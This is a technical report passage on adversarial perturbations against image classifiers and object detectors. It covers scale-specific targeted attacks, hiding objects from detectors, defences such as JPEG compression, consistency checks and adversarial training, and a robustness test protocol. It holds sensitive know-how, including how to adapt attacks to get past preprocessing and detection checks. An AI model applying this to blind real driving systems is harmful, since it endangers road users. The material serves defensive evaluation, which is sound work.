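$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i} J\big(f(T(x+\delta;\, \theta_i)),\, y_i^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

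Here $T(\cdot\,; \theta_i)$ resizes the image by the factor $\theta_i$, and $y_i^*$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants at that size. The attack is targeted, so it minimises the loss. If $y_i^*$ were the same at every size, this would be an ordinary attack averaged over scales, as in EOT. To make each effect work over a small range of sizes, the attack also averages over factors within 0.1 of each $\theta_i$.

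The stripes in the earlier table suggest how one perturbation can do this. Take two neighbouring pixels that the attack changes by $a$ and $b$, and write

$$m = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Halving the image by averaging leaves only $m$. The attacker can choose $m$ for its effect at half size, then choose $d$ to change the effect at full size without altering the smaller image. The two parts share the budget, because the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$ equals $|m| + |d|$. For example, if $a = 8$ and $b = -2$, then $m = 3$ and $d = 5$, which add up to 8.

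On classifiers, Tan and colleagues chose three random target labels for each of 1,000 images, one per scale, and used a budget of 8/255. Success means that the model gives the chosen label at the matching scale:

| Scale | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 87.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 98.7% | 83.1% | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 99.6% | 80.3% | 75.9% | 100.0% |

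Resizing alone can't produce these results. Inception v3 classifies only 29.3% of clean images correctly at half size, but its mistakes would rarely match a label picked at random from 1,000. Resizing matters more in the tests where any wrong label counts. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception v3 96.9% of the time near half size, but resizing alone causes errors on about 71% of images.

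A single perturbation can have more than three effects. Tan and colleagues tried up to 25 targets in one perturbation, and the attack succeeded less often as they added more. They could fit more targets into a perturbation for ResNet-50 than for Inception v3 or ViT-L/16.

For detectors, they used COCO images with objects from three classes. The perturbation had to hide one class at half size, the second at the original size and the third at 1.5 times that size. With full access to each detector and a budget of 10/255, it hid these shares of the intended objects:

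| Scale | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | FCOS | DETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 54% | 97% | 72% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 95% | 69% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 32% | 100% | 41% |

These figures are weaker evidence of scale dependence than they look. They count only the objects that were supposed to disappear, so a perturbation that hid everything at every scale would score 100% throughout. Some objects may also disappear at half size because they are small.

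In a second detection experiment, the perturbation had to hide every object when someone zoomed in by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and leave the objects detectable otherwise. It hid 89% of them from Faster R-CNN in the zoom range, while accuracy outside that range was 94%. For YOLOv3 the figures were 95% and 99%, and for DETR 54% and 77%. At least for the first two detectors, the same perturbation was highly effective in the zoom range and nearly harmless outside it.

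Tan and colleagues optimised for these differences, so their results don't show how often ordinary perturbations behave this way. Van Lier and colleagues' overlay, for instance, worked well beyond the sizes it was trained on. But success at one scale doesn't guarantee success at another, so an attacker who wants invariance has to optimise for it and check the result at each size.

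## Which defences hold, and how should a detector be tested?

The simplest defence is to compress or resize every image before it reaches the detector, which sometimes disrupts the perturbation. In the AFOG test described above, resizing the attacked images reversed most of the attack's effect. But AFOG doesn't average over image sizes, and this defence is much weaker against attacks that do.

### Compressing and resizing the input

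With a defence $D$ that transforms the input image $x$, the detector computes $f(D(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. An attack that averages over transformations raises the loss of $f(t(x))$ for many random transformations $t$. If $D$ is one of those transformations, or close to one, the attack already raises the loss of a defended detector. Resizing the image by a random factor doesn't help much, because the attacker can draw factors from the same range.

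A defender can choose a change outside the range the attack was designed to withstand, such as shrinking the image to half its size. But that also shrinks a 15-pixel traffic light to about 7 pixels, and an attacker who learns of the defence can design the attack for a wider range.

Liang and Pun tested two mild defences on the adversarial images they had made with YOLOv5s: JPEG compression at quality 90, and reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 6. The table gives the mean AP50:95 of their ten detectors for three of the attacks. Without an attack, the mean is 40.15.

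| Attack | No defence | JPEG | 6 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA, old boxes | 12.18 | 13.05 | 12.22 |
| SIA, aligned boxes | 2.85 | 3.42 | 2.87 |
| BSR, old boxes | 21.08 | 22.05 | 21.13 |
| BSR, aligned boxes | 5.60 | 6.31 | 5.63 |
| I-C, old boxes | 27.16 | 27.78 | 22.64 |
| I-C, aligned boxes | 4.81 | 5.44 | 4.83 |

The aligned attacks remove 35 to 37 points, and JPEG restores 0.6 or 0.7 of them. Reducing the bit depth restores almost nothing. (The 22.64 is probably a misprint, since it would mean that the defence helped the attacker by 4.5 points.)

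The size of the rounding explains the bit-depth result. Six bits leave 64 levels about 4 apart, so rounding moves a value by at most about 2, while the attack can move it by 10. Coarser rounding may not fix this. With 3 bits, the levels are about 36 apart and a change of 10 usually disappears, but a little over a quarter of the time it moves the value to the next level and becomes a change of 36. Averaged over many pixels, the perturbation remains, with added noise.

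Quality 90 is also a mild setting for JPEG, which rounds the frequency components of small image blocks. In the usual implementation, the rounding steps at quality 50 are five times as large. Pandey and colleagues tested quality 50 against AugTrans, along with bit-depth reduction, Gaussian smoothing, median filtering and random resizing. JPEG at quality 50 worked best, lowering the average number of detections per image on COCO from 89.31 to 84.91.

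That figure is hard to interpret because it counts detections, not accuracy. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, so most of the 89 boxes must be false, and removing four or five of them could leave the detector just as useless. Some of the removed boxes may also have been correct. AP scores for clean and attacked images under each defence would measure accuracy directly.

Pandey and colleagues attribute the result partly to AugTrans having optimised over similar transformations. This explanation fits random resizing better than JPEG compression, because AugTrans uses only the former. Optimising over resizing may still help against JPEG indirectly, since a perturbation that survives interpolation probably contains less of the fine detail that compression removes. But neither paper reports results for a plain momentum attack under the same defences, so it isn't clear how much of the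 resistance comes from averaging over transformations.

### Checking whether predictions agree

A defender can instead try to recognise attacked images and reject them. If the perturbation is fragile, slightly changing an attacked image should change the model's output, while the output for a clean image should stay roughly the same.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on models that label every pixel, in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. Their "scale" check blurs the image instead of resizing it, then measures how well the new segmentation matches the original. They scored the check by AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the check scored close to 100% against attackers who didn't know about it.

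They then let the attacker adapt. Blurring is a convolution, so the attacker can add it to the network as an extra first layer and attack the combination. When the Houdini attack made one of the models output a picture of Hello Kitty, the AUC fell to 78% with light blur and 0% with stronger blur. An AUC of 0% means that every attacked image matches its blurred copy better than any clean image matches its own. The check worked better when the attacker's target was a plain colour, with AUCs from 71% to 100%.

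Another check in the same study withstood attack. It cuts out random pairs of overlapping 512 × 512 patches, segments each separately, and compares the results where they overlap. The AUC stayed near 100% even when the attacker targeted the whole image and up to 50 random patches together. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible patches. If the attacker kept the same patches throughout, a harder test would be to draw new ones at every step, as expectation over transformation does. The attacker also had an unusually ambitious goal, which was to paint a chosen picture over an entire street scene. Hiding one car might disturb the patches much less.

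A similar check for detectors would run the detector at two image sizes and compare the boxes. It would have trouble catching the attacks in this report, because they are optimised for roughly this agreement across sizes. A detector's output also varies on clean images, as Manfredi and Wang showed with one-pixel shifts, so the defender would have to tolerate some disagreement.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, compares two models instead of two sizes. It runs an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image. A box and an outlined object match if they have the same label and their boxes have an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With $M$ matches, $N_{det}$ detected boxes and $N_{seg}$ outlined objects, the consistency score simplifies to

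$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 9 and 8 of them match, $C$ is 0.84. If an attack causes the detector to produce 60 boxes and the segmentation model to produce 20 outlines, with 4 matches, $C$ is 0.1. The system flags any image whose $C$ is below a chosen threshold.

The tests used 1,000 driving images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 30 pairs of models. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar backbones. An attack on one model transferred to the other but caused different mistakes in each, and the check detects those differences.

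The researchers also built an attack on both models that rewards similar outputs. For one pair of models, the average consistency score was 0.52 under this attack, compared with 0.34 under a joint attack without that reward and 0.91 on clean images. The lowest AUC they report against it is 0.95, much better than the blur check's. However, the attack still cut the detector's mAP from 29.8 on clean images to 1.2, so an attacker could accept much less damage in exchange for more consistent outputs.

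A narrower attack would be harder to catch. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and the attacker then hides one of them, a pedestrian, from both. The remaining nine still match, so $C$ is 1. The system processes 20 images per second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 12 false alarms a minute. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify what is on the road.

### Training on attacked images

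Adversarial training adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned a YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, on attacked VOC images. They compared OSFD with CAA, the mislabelling attack EBAD, and PhantomSponges, a universal perturbation that adds false boxes.

The best mix for YOLOv3 was 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD at a budget of 50/255. Scores are AP50, and the number after an attack's name is its strength setting out of 255:

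| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD-50 | CAA-30 | PhantomSponges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD-50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Training on the mix lowers the score on clean images by 2.8 points and raises it by more than 60 under OSFD. It also helps against CAA, which wasn't in the training set. The two attacks in the mix do different kinds of damage, so a detector trained on both has to learn to keep its boxes and its labels correct. When Winter and colleagues ignored class labels and scored only whether YOLOv3 found the objects, EBAD-50 lowered the score from 79.6 to 64.0, while OSFD lowered it to 5.2.

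For Faster R-CNN, the same mix raised the score under OSFD from 3.4 to 65.8 but lowered the clean score from 79.3 to 74.3. Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because replacing some with clean ones usually lost more robustness than it gained in clean accuracy. Small differences between mixes shouldn't count for much, though. A YOLOv3 trained on half OSFD images and half clean ones scored 71.8 on clean images, while one trained without clean images scored 73.5, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs.

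It is less certain that these detectors would withstand a new attack. Winter and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the test perturbations on the retrained weights, and the scores suggest that they didn't. Under a weaker version of CAA, the YOLOv3 trained on the mix scores 73.7, slightly more than its 73.0 on clean images. An attack optimised against that detector should at least lower its score. If the perturbations came from the original detectors, the table shows only that retraining defeats old perturbations, which is much easier than resisting new ones.

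Two other results support this concern. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly trained a YOLOv10 against patches and then optimised new patches against the hardened detectors. The detectors recovered only part of their performance against the new patches. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* retrained a Faster R-CNN with RobustDet, a form of adversarial training that adapts the network's filters to each image, and then attacked the retrained model directly. The defence lowered the model's clean mAP from 30.2 to 19.8. Under attack, the defended model scored 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the undefended one. The researchers think better training settings could improve both the clean and attacked scores of the defended model.

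*LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training usually depends on one attack objective, budget and loss, which may limit protection against unfamiliar attacks. It adds that certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, are still at an early stage for detection.

Nobody appears to have published adversarial training for detectors that deliberately varies object size. Training on OSFD, which changes object sizes by less than 10%, comes closest. Pandey and colleagues propose training against object-aware transformations as future work. One version would resize each training image by a random factor, from half to double, compute an aligned attack at that size, and train on the result with the boxes adjusted to match. Separate scores for small, medium and large objects would then show whether the extra sizes helped.

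### A test protocol

The following steps are for someone with access to a detector's weights and a labelled test set.

1. **Fix the budget and check it on the saved images.** Budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would show how quickly accuracy falls. Measure the largest pixel change in the finished files, because the same setting means different things in different attack code. It also helps to report LPIPS, the perceptual distance used in the 2026 benchmark. Winter and colleagues found that perturbations below about 0.2 were hard to see and those above 0.3 left visible artefacts.

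2. **Move the boxes with the image.** Misaligned labels can make a detector look robust. Check for this by testing each attack on its own surrogate. I-C with the old boxes left its surrogate, YOLOv5s, with an AP50:95 of 19.76, while the aligned version left 0.79. A high score in this check usually means that the attack is faulty.

3. **Use several surrogates, including one with a backbone like the target's.** A single surrogate can badly understate the risk. Aligned DEM left YOLOv12-l with 14.85 when the surrogate was YOLOv8n, but only 6.90 when it was YOLOv5s. Report the worst result as well as the average, since an attacker is free to choose the best surrogate.

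4. **Include transformer detectors among the targets.** This matters most when choosing a detector or planning to replace one, because results on convolutional models may not carry over. Test more than one backbone, and attack each detector directly as well as by transfer, since DINO with a Swin-L backbone resisted only transferred attacks.

5. **Report AP separately for small, medium and large objects, before and after the attack.** An overall score can hide a failure on distant pedestrians. Give both the points lost and the share lost, because they can suggest opposite conclusions. The Faster R-CNN with RobustDet lost 5.7 points on small objects and 24.8 on large ones, which makes small objects look safer. But it kept 30% of its score on small objects and 32% on large ones, so the relative damage was almost the same.

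6. **Vary the input size.** Resize the finished adversarial images to, say, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times their original size, and do the same to the clean images to see how much accuracy resizing costs by itself. Include an attack that averages over this whole range, since one made at a single size may fail for reasons that a better attacker could fix. Keep each object in the size class it had in the original image, or the classes will contain different objects at each size. For patches, vary the size of the patch relative to the object too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) notes that earlier patch defences were designed for one fixed ratio and shows that the ratio affects how well a defence works.

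7. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Put any preprocessing inside the attack and compute gradients through it. Rounding, as in JPEG, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, average over many draws. If it rejects suspicious images, add a term to the loss that rewards passing the check, and try hiding a single object as well as causing as many errors as possible. After adversarial training, compute new perturbations on the new weights.

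The full protocol can take a lot of computing time. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, OSFD took 44 seconds per image on an older graphics card, which comes to about 61 hours for COCO's 5,000 validation images with one surrogate and one budget. A first pass on 500 images would take about six hours. It makes sense to start with the adapted attack on the detector's own weights, at the largest budget. If the detector withstands that, transfer attacks are still worth running, because one that does more damage than the direct attack shows that the direct attack was too weak.
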